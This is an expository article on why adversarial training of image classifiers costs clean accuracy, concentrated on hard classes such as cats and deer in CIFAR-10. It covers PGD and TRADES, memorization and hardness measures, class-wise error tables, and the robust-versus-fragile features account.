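# Why adversarial training costs the most accuracy on hard classes and hard images

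## Adversarial training, its accuracy cost, and how hard images are identified

Adversarial training is a way of training image classifiers so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not change the label the classifier gives it. The method works to a useful degree, but the model makes more mistakes on unaltered images than the same network does after standard training, which uses only unaltered images. Much of the research on both effects uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten equal-sized classes that include cats, dogs, cars and ships. Researchers train on 50,000 of the photographs and test on the other 10,000.

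Adversarial training reduces accuracy more on some classes than on others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer ResNet, a common type of network, with standard training and with adversarial training. The network misclassified 11.3% of unaltered cat images after standard training and 34.8% after adversarial training. For unaltered ship images, the error rate rose from 3.5% to 6.4%. Accuracy therefore fell by 23.5 percentage points on cats and 2.9 on ships, although the training set has as many cats as ships and the procedure treats them identically. Several explanations have been given for why adversarial training reduces accuracy, but not all of them predict a gap like this.

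### The training objective and the attack inside it

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that a classifier labels wrongly although it is "imperceptibly similar" to a correctly labeled original. Nobody has a workable definition of imperceptible similarity, so researchers usually use a numerical limit instead. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit, called the perturbation radius and written ε = 8/255, allows each colour value of a pixel to change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. An attack may change every pixel by the full amount at once, and standard training gives no protection against that. In the experiment with the cats and ships, the attack made the standard network mislabel every test image in every class.

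Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence into a single formula that most later work still uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's parameters, δ the perturbation, and L the loss, which grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the permitted perturbation with the largest loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters to make this worst-case loss low on average.

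The formula does not require lower clean accuracy. The permitted perturbations include leaving the image unchanged (δ = 0), so the worst-case loss is always at least as large as the loss on the clean image, and a model with zero worst-case loss on every image would also classify every clean image correctly. Clean accuracy falls because no model gets near zero worst-case loss on new images, and when that loss remains above zero, the parameters that minimize it can differ from those that do best on clean images.

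Computing the inner maximum exactly is not feasible for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The attack begins at a random point within the radius. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction of change that would raise the loss for each colour value. It keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value outside the limit to the nearest allowed value. For example, a colour value of 120 may range from 112 to 128, and the random start might put it at 117. If the gradient stays positive, steps of size 2 carry it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would reach 129, so the projection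 returns it to 128, where it stays. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2. The network then trains on the perturbed image with its original label, and the next time the same image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point.

An earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of the full size ε. It needs much less computation, but at large radii the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against it overfitted to its narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Their case for using PGD to approximate the true maximum loss is empirical. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that methods which follow gradients will seldom find a much worse perturbation, though they acknowledge that a rare one could exist within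 the radius.

### TRADES

A high worst-case loss can mean that the model was wrong about the image to begin with, or that it was right and changed its answer under perturbation. Zhang and colleagues separated these two failings with an identity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The robust error on the left is the share of images for which some permitted perturbation produces a wrong label. The natural error is the share the model misclassifies without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes.

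Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For problems with more than two classes, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a loss that, for one labeled image, amounts to

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the label probabilities p for the clean image with those for its perturbed version x′. Raising the weight β makes the model's predictions more stable but worsens its fit to the clean data. The second term does not use the true label, so TRADES penalizes a change in prediction even when the original prediction was wrong.

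Zhang and colleagues motivate the balance between clean accuracy and robustness with a toy case in which the two aims conflict completely. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and their label alternates between negative and positive every ε. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly has a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of a place where the label changes. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the clean points, and its robust error is also 50% because no perturbation can change its prediction. The labels of real photographs don't alternate at the scale of 8/255, but explanations of the accuracy cost differ on how closely real datasets resemble this example.

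### How large the cost is

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attack may perturb each image within the radius. The accuracy cost is clean accuracy after standard training minus clean accuracy after adversarial training, with all else equal.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A better attack might lower the number further, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit. Many later studies therefore use AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Measuring clean accuracy requires no attack, so the drop in clean accuracy is a more certain figure.

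The first row of the table below comes from Mądry and colleagues. The others come from *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), which took networks pretrained on the large ImageNet collection and compared them before and after adversarial training of all their parameters. ViT and Swin are transformers, a newer family of networks than the ResNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and TinyImageNet has 200.

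| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy cost (points) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 (2017) | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 | 45.8% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 (2026) | 96.26% | 85.04% | 11.2 | 43.60% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 (2026) | 94.49% | 83.09% | 11.4 | 42.60% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 (2026) | 87.26% | 72.00% | 15.3 | 39.03% |
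| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 (2026) | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.0 | 24.42% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet (2026) | 80.94% | 58.82% | 22.1 | 18.64% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points for an early model in 2017, and lowers it by around 11 for a typical pretrained ViT in 2026. These are ordinary results of the standard recipe, not leaderboard records, and they don't establish a trend because the 2017 network had no pretraining. But they suggest that newer architectures alone have not solved the problem. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports 87.19% clean accuracy for a wide ResNet after PGD training, almost the same as the 2017 figure. Robust accuracy has improved since then, with the wide ResNet reaching 56.44% under a PGD attack and 51.80% under a stronger one.

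The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the radius ε. The same design reached 94.17% clean accuracy at ε = 2/255, 91.78% at 4/255, and 87.19% at 8/255, a fairly steady drop of a little over one point for each additional 1/255.

Switching from PGD training to TRADES can lower clean accuracy while raising robust accuracy, or it can raise both slightly. Lee and colleagues found that the switch lowered clean accuracy to 85.66% and raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 54.08%. On ViT-B, Wang and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy from 85.04% to 86.24% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.16% to 41.38%.

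### Measures of hardness

These figures are all averages, and to explain them we need to know which images the model stops classifying correctly. The usual answer is "the hard ones", but that is informative only if hard images are identified by something other than the loss of accuracy.

The most carefully built measure is the memorization score. Vitaly Feldman proposed it in earlier theoretical work, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to estimate it. For a training algorithm A, a training set S and its i-th image,

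$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first probability is the chance that a model h trained on the full set gives image i its listed label. The second is the same chance when image i is left out of training. Both chances are taken over the randomness in training, such as the initial parameters. A typical photograph of a cat scores close to 0, because the model can learn to label it from other cat photographs. An image scores close to 1 if the model gives it the listed label only after training on it.

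Computing the score directly from its definition would require retraining many times without each image in turn, which means millions of runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data, and used the same models to score every image in a dataset. About 70% of the models had seen any given image, and the difference in accuracy on that image between those models and the rest estimates its score.

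Influence extends the idea from a training image to a test image:

$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

The influence of training image i on test image j is the gain in accuracy on j from having i in the training set. Influence is useful here because the accuracy loss is measured on test images, which have no memorization score of their own. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended strongly on just one training image.

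Both quantities come from standard training. A score near 0 can mean either that the model gets the image right whether or not it trained on it, or that it gets the image wrong either way. The second case is rare because standard training fits nearly all of its training images. If the score were computed with a procedure that leaves many images unfitted, images that no model learned would look as easy as the most typical ones.

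Feldman and Zhang inspected the images with high memorization scores and found a mixture of atypical images, outliers and mislabeled images, so a high score alone does not show why an image is unusual. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize much of the literature for treating rare but valid images and plain errors as the same thing, although only the valid images are worth learning. Measuring memorization is separate from Feldman's theory of why models memorize, which rests on datasets having a long tail of rare cases. The related consistency score, or C-score, is the probability that models trained on random subsets without an image give it its listed label. For images that standard training fits, it is roughly one minus the memorization score.

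The other two measures are far cheaper, because they come from watching a single training run. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, use learning stability, the share of epochs (full passes through the training data) in which the model classifies an image correctly under attack:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t\in\{1,\dots,T\}: f(t,\,x+\delta)=y\}\big|$$

where f(t, ·) is the model at epoch t, and T is the number of epochs. They measure it in adversarial training. Many of the images with the lowest stability look ambiguous or fit their labels poorly, and Dong and colleagues checked by hand that label errors alone do not account for them.

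Lee and colleagues use accumulated 0-1 loss, which counts the epochs in which the model gets an image wrong. They stop counting at epoch 90, shortly before the learning rate first drops. Either standard or adversarial training can produce this count. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, a measure of this type has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the C-score, so a single training run can recover much of the information that the C-score draws from thousands of models. When Lee and colleagues study adversarial training, they count the adversarially trained model's own errors on clean images.

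### The risk of circular evidence

If images are ranked by learning stability, finding that adversarially trained models do worst on the bottom tenth is nearly circular, since those images rank low because adversarially trained models kept getting them wrong. The finding cannot show that the accuracy loss falls on images that are hard for independent reasons, such as being rare, ambiguous or mislabeled. Accumulated 0-1 loss from an adversarially trained model is even more circular for studying clean accuracy, because it counts that model's mistakes on clean images.

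Dong and colleagues found that their ranking stays much the same across random initializations, network designs and three methods of adversarial training, which rules out chance. They argue from this that the ranking reflects something intrinsic to the images. But every run they compared used adversarial training, so an image could rank at the bottom in all of them for a reason that exists only in adversarial training.

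One solution is to choose the images with a measure from standard training, then examine how adversarial training affects them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) do this on CIFAR-100 in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*. They call a training image atypical if its memorization score exceeds 0.15, which is true of about 40% of the training set, and typical if the score is below 0.02. A test image is atypical if an atypical training image has an influence above 0.15 on it.

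A comparison by Lee and colleagues bears on whether an independent ranking picks out images that matter to adversarial training. Their method softens the training labels of hard images, so that training pushes the model less toward full confidence on them. When accumulated 0-1 loss was used to identify the hard images, accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 51.80% to 54.03%, and clean accuracy barely changed (87.19% to 87.13%). When a C-score from a standard model was used instead, robust accuracy rose only to 52.9%, but clean accuracy also rose, to 88.05%. The pattern repeated under TRADES. The differences are small, and I would not rely on them heavily, but they suggest that the two rankings overlap without being interchangeable.

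Experiments that remove or relabel hard images partly avoid the problem even when the measure of difficulty is circular, because researchers can measure the effect on the other images, which the selection does not determine in advance. However, the hard images that Lee and colleagues select come very unevenly from the ten classes, so a finding about hard images may partly be a finding about hard classes. Dong and colleagues avoid this in their main demonstration by ranking images within each class and splitting every class in half.

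With these cautions in mind, we can measure the accuracy loss by class and by image, and compare it with what each explanation predicts. Do the classes and images on which a model loses accuracy show why it loses it?

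## Which classes lose the most accuracy

The earlier cat and ship figures come from Xu and colleagues, who measured all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They trained one PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of the 18-layer ResNet, with standard training and another with PGD adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, each for 200 epochs. The table gives the share of clean test images each network misclassified in each class. The last column gives the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

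| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, adversarial | Increase (points) | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 16.9 | 31.6% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 14.6 | 25.3% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 7.7 | 55.1% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 7.5 | 48.5% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 5.2 | 57.7% |
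| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 4.6 | 53.0% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 65.7% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 59.2% |

Clean error rose in every class, and the average went from 5.8% to 16.2%. Cats, dogs, birds and deer account for 69% of the added errors, and cats and dogs alone for 39%. The error on horses rose by less than the error on trucks or planes, so the divide is not simply between animals and vehicles.

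The four classes that lost the most clean accuracy also gained the least robustness. On cars, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from zero to 65.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. On cats, it raised robust accuracy only to 17.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points.

Small differences in the table don't mean much, because elsewhere in the paper Xu and colleagues report that after adversarial training, the error is 32.8% for cats and 33.8% for the worst class.

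### The same classes in other set-ups

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network, a wide ResNet. Dogs lost the most clean accuracy (17.2 points), followed by birds (15.0), cats (14.6) and deer (11.2), while cars and ships lost 3.0 points each. So the same four classes account for most of the loss, but which one loses the most depends on the network.

Switching to TRADES changed little. With the weight β at 1, the average clean error was 14.6% and the worst class's error was 31.2%. With β at 6, these errors were 19.6% and 39.1%.

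The pattern extends beyond photographs of animals to SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from pictures of house numbers. The standard network had its highest error rates on 8s and 3s, and adversarial training raised the error most on those same digits, from 6.1% to 19.8% on 8s and from 5.8% to 15.8% on 3s. On 1s, the error rose only from 2.7% to 6.2%.

Two further checks, each using a different kind of robustness, gave a similar ranking of classes. One used the l2 norm, which limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each colour value. The other used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, allowing a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Randomized smoothing does not train on adversarial examples, so large class gaps can apparently arise without the search for a worst-case perturbation.

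In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) surveyed the widest range of set-ups. They wrote down their questions and methods before running the experiments, which makes it harder to report only the set-ups that worked. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that two networks have the same pattern of strong and weak classes, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated.

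Most of these comparisons used standard training. Every pair of architectures had a similarity above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet. Agreement was weakest on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where two small networks had a similarity of only 0.64. Changing the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where similarities stayed above 0.97.

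Benz and colleagues then compared five adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found similarities above 0.92. A standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one also had broadly the same weak classes, but the gaps were larger after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet56 averaged 92.9% clean accuracy, and its worst class was about 9 points below that. After adversarial training, the average was 78.9%, and the worst class was about 30 points below that.

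Since the ranking hardly depends on the network or the optimizer, Benz and colleagues attribute it to the data. The weak classes tend to closely resemble another class. Cats and dogs have the lowest accuracy in CIFAR-10 largely because networks mistake them for each other, about equally often in both directions. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups, and networks confuse classes within the "people" group far more often than they confuse people with reptiles. The accuracy gaps appeared both in a dataset built mainly from robust features and in one built mainly from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

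The gap between the best and worst classes widens when there are more classes. Ahn, in *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, an undated student report, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100. PGD training lowered average clean accuracy from 69.4% to 49.6%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 87% on the best class and from 39% to 1% on the worst. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so 1% is one correctly classified image. Ahn also varied the radius from 1/255 to 16/255 and found that the spread of clean accuracy between classes grew with it. Accuracy on chairs stayed close to the standard network's even at the largest radius, while accuracy on foxes fell below 20%.

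### Points and proportions

The wider gaps between classes could simply result from lower average accuracy, if anything that makes a classifier worse does so mainly on the classes that were already difficult. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and answer it with a theorem about two artificial classes, in which adversarial training raises the error on the harder class and lowers it on the easier one. The theorem cannot settle the matter for CIFAR-10, where the error rose in all ten classes.

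Hard classes may lose the most accuracy simply because more of their images were already close to being misclassified. Suppose a network scores each image's true label above the next-best label by some margin, and a change to training shrinks every margin by the same amount. The network will then misclassify the images whose margins were already small. A class with many such images had more errors before the change and will also gain more, so we shouldn't expect every class to lose the same number of percentage points.

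After standard training, the network's error rate was already about six times as high on cats as on cars (11.3% against 1.8%). Xu and colleagues describe the class differences at this stage as negligible, and they are fairly small in percentage points. Adversarial training slightly reduced the ratio of cat errors to car errors, to 5.7.

Two other ways of measuring the loss make the comparison fairer. One divides the error after adversarial training by the error after standard training. The other uses log-odds, and takes the change

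$$\Delta=\ln\frac{e_{\text{adv}}}{1-e_{\text{adv}}}-\ln\frac{e_{\text{std}}}{1-e_{\text{std}}}$$

where e is the error rate. For cats, the odds of an error went from 0.127 to 0.534, a 4.2-fold rise, and the logarithm of 4.2 is about 1.4. Log-odds are useful because they have no ceiling, whereas an error rate of 60% cannot double. The ratios and log-odds below are a new calculation from the published error rates and do not appear in the paper.

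| Class | Increase in clean error (points) | Error multiplied by | Rise in log-odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 16.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Deer | 14.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Car | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Cat | 23.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Plane | 7.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 16.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Frog | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Truck | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Horse | 4.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Ship | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Hard classes lose the most accuracy in percentage points, but mostly not in proportion to their original error. Adversarial training roughly tripled the error on both cats and cars, with a slightly larger ratio for cars. Across the ten classes, the error after standard training has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the increase in percentage points but only 0.33 with the ratio, which is indistinguishable from zero for ten classes.

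Percentage points still matter to anyone who uses the classifier, because they measure how many more images it gets wrong. The proportions are more useful for finding the cause, and they suggest that much of the gap between classes needs no special explanation.

The spread in accuracy across classes gives a rough idea of how much. If adversarial training multiplied every class's error by the same factor, the standard deviation of accuracy between classes would grow by that factor. The third column of the next table shows the spread expected under this rule, which is again a new calculation, based on figures from Xu and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and from Ahn for CIFAR-100.

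| Network, dataset and method | Spread, standard (points) | Spread predicted by equal scaling | Spread observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10, PGD | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, PGD | 2.4 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-100, PGD | 12.7 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-100, TRADES | 12.7 | 21.7 | 17.3 |

For PGD training, multiplying every class's error by the same factor accounts for most of the wider spread in accuracy between classes. On CIFAR-100, this predicts 85% accuracy for the best class and zero for the worst, close to the 87% and 1% that Ahn measured. The results of Benz and colleagues also fit, since the worst class of their ResNet56 had about 2.3 times the average error after standard training and about 2.4 times after adversarial training.

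Some published comparisons make the effect of adversarial training look larger than this. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the variance in accuracy between classes on CIFAR-10 is 28 times as large after adversarial training as after standard training. But it compares the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy with the standard model's clean accuracy. Using clean accuracy for both models, the variance for PreAct-ResNet18 is 11 times as large, and equal scaling alone would make it about 8 times as large.

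The same problem affects newer evidence. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. It calculated a certified score for each class rather than accuracy. This score is based on the model's confidence in the right label over the others, and gives a lower bound on the average size of the perturbation needed to change the model's answer. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four. Most of these models date from 2019 to 2021. Some were trained with large amounts of extra or synthetic data, so such data does not remove the weakness on cats.

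Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models have larger class gaps. This is true of the difference between the strongest and weakest class, which ranges from 0.11 to 0.43. But the more robust models are more equal by the Gini coefficient in the same tables, which measures inequality relative to the average score and is 0 when all classes are equal. The coefficient is between 0.11 and 0.14 for the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores, and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the five with the lowest.

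### Where equal scaling fails

Some classes have similar error rates before adversarial training but different ones after it, which equal scaling does not explain. The standard PreAct-ResNet18 misclassified 61 of 1,000 deer and 52 of 1,000 horses, a difference well within chance. After adversarial training, it misclassified 208 deer and 98 horses, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The wide ResNet showed the same pattern, with errors rising from 6.2% to 17.4% on deer and from 4.6% to 9.4% on horses. On SVHN, the digits 0 and 6 both started with an error rate of 3.6% but ended at 8.8% and 13.3%, respectively.

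The two classes in each pair were about equally hard for a standard network but lost very different amounts of accuracy under adversarial training. Standard clean accuracy doesn't show what separates deer from horses, so class difficulty alone can't explain why their losses differ.

Models with similar average accuracy can have different gaps between classes, depending on the training method. In Ahn's experiments, TRADES had a slightly lower average clean accuracy than PGD training (47.7% against 49.6%), but its worst class reached 11% instead of 1%, and its accuracy varied less across classes. This result comes from one small network in a student report, and the two methods differed much less on CIFAR-10, where the worst class had about twice the average error under both. Still, reweighting the classes during adversarial training can also narrow the gap at almost the same average accuracy,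 which supports the same conclusion.

The effect on robust accuracy is the most uneven across classes. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at radii from 4/255 to 16/255 and tested them all against attacks of radius 16/255. The table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet50 under FGSM, a one-step attack.

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all classes |
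|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Training at a larger radius raised average accuracy by 12 points and accuracy on ships by 28, while accuracy on cats and deer fell. The standard deviation between classes rose from about 11 points to about 20. The average and the standard deviation also both rose under stronger attacks and with two other networks. Some of the widening is expected when accuracies start near zero and have room to grow. But an effect that moves every class in the same direction can't explain why ships became more robust and cats became less robust.

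Ma and colleagues interpret this to mean that adversarial training improves the average at the expense of the vulnerable classes. Their evidence concerns robust accuracy at twice the usual radius and does not show that clean accuracy behaves the same way. However, cats and deer do respond differently from horses and ships when the radius grows, and deer and horses are the pair that equal scaling failed to explain.

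### Other changes that lower accuracy unevenly

If these gaps appear simply because adversarial training makes a network worse, other ways of making a network worse should produce similar gaps. One such way is pruning, which sets a large share of a network's parameters to zero to reduce the compute needed to run it and doesn't involve adversarial examples. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested which classes changed in accuracy by more or less than the average.

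On ImageNet, removing 90% of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the change in 637 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly from the average. Among those classes, the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. On CIFAR-10, the same level of pruning affected only two of the ten classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the pruned network still had enough parameters for such a small task.

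The test corrects for average accuracy by subtracting it from the accuracy of each class. A class therefore counts as affected whenever its loss in points differs from the average loss, which would happen even if every class lost the same proportion of its accuracy. The 637 affected classes show that the loss is uneven, but not that it is more uneven than such a general decline would produce.

Hooker and colleagues also identified individual images that pruned and unpruned networks usually labeled differently. On CIFAR-10, unpruned networks classified only 43.6% of these images correctly, compared with 94.9% of the whole test set. In a study with 85 participants, people judged the ImageNet label wrong or inadequate for 20% of such images, compared with 9% of the others. A fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, was needed for 44% of such images and 9% of the others.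 The selection method explains some of these differences, because an image whose usual label changes after pruning was probably a close call beforehand. But pruning disproportionately affects ambiguous and mislabeled images even though it involves no perturbation, so finding the same pattern in adversarial training would not by itself show that the perturbation is the cause.

Differentially private training, a second candidate, limits how much anyone can learn from a model about any one training example. It caps the size of each example's gradient, so no example can change the parameters much, and then adds random noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that accuracy fell most in classes that were rare or already had low accuracy, an effect they call "the poor become poorer."

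One experiment cut the number of 8s in MNIST's training set from 5,851 to 500. A standard network still classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. With private training, which caps each example's gradient and adds noise, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s. The error on 8s grew nearly eightfold, while the error on 2s doubled. The rare class had larger gradients early in training, so the cap removed more of what the network could have learned from it. The cap alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the loss occurred only when noise was added too.

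CIFAR-10 has no rare classes, so this mechanism cannot directly explain the low accuracy on cats. Private training also does not always reduce accuracy most for the group that already had the lowest accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) includes a case in which private training reduced accuracy more for men, although the standard model was less accurate on women.

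Benz and colleagues also tested a standard ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 images altered by fog, frost, blur and other natural corruptions. Cats were the weakest class under adversarial attack, but dogs were the weakest under most of the corruptions. With Gaussian noise, the network labeled many images from other classes as frogs, so its accuracy on frogs was unusually high. Different kinds of damage evidently affect the classes differently, although cats and dogs, the most similar pair, tend to have low accuracy under most of them.

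These comparisons lack a standard model with the same average accuracy as the damaged one. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) included one in their study of private training, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They trained a wide ResNet privately on CIFAR-10 to about 81% accuracy. Its gaps between classes were much larger than those of a standard network with 93% accuracy, but similar to those of a standard network whose training was stopped early, at about 80%. Cats were the weakest class for both the private network and the one stopped early. At any given level of average accuracy during training, the private network did at least as well on cats as the standard one.

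So for balanced classes, the extra unfairness of private training was what one would expect of any network that had learned less. This no longer held when Berrada and colleagues made a class rare. With only a tenth of the cat images left in the training set, the private network reached about 75% accuracy overall but never predicted "cat". The order of difficulty also varied somewhat with the privacy settings. The networks did worse on deer than on dogs under strict settings, and worse on dogs under looser ones.

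Across their 50 private runs, which differed only in random seed, accuracy on individual classes varied so much that it was unclear which class was worst. Some runs labeled too few images as cats, and others labeled too many. Averaging the parameters over the course of training removed most of this variation. Class accuracy varied much less among the early-stopped standard networks. An accuracy gap between classes measured in a single run can therefore be misleading, particularly for two classes that a network easily confuses.

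The same control could be applied to adversarial training by stopping a standard network at about 84% clean accuracy, the level of the adversarially trained PreAct-ResNet18, and comparing the two networks class by class over several runs. Xu and colleagues and Benz and colleagues compared fully trained networks, so their figures don't provide this comparison. Deer and horses would be a better test than cats and ships, because equal scaling already predicts a large gap between cats and ships. If the partly trained network also made twice as many errors on deer as on horses, the uneven loss would be a normal sign of incomplete learning, and the remaining question would be why adversarial training leaves so much unlearned. If it did not, perturbations must affect deer in a way that they do not affect horses.

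## The view that useful but fragile features are given up

Many patterns in an image help a network predict its label, but an attacker can reverse some of them with a perturbation too small to notice. Adversarial training makes the network stop using these patterns. If they helped on ordinary images, clean accuracy falls, and it should fall most for the classes that depended on them most. For example, a standard network makes about as many mistakes on deer as on horses, but it may recognize the two animals by different kinds of pattern, so adversarial training could reduce accuracy more on one than on the other.

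Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a theoretical model in which every robust classifier must lose some accuracy.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example consists of d + 1 numbers, which stand in for the features of an image:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

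The strong feature x₁ matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is a small distance η from zero, on the label's side. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature then has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier will rely on the weak features, because together they predict the label better than the strong one.

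An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, or twice η, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, measured in the direction of the label. This change is tiny compared with a weak feature's natural variation, but it gives the average of the weak features the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. It can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but relying on that feature alone lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

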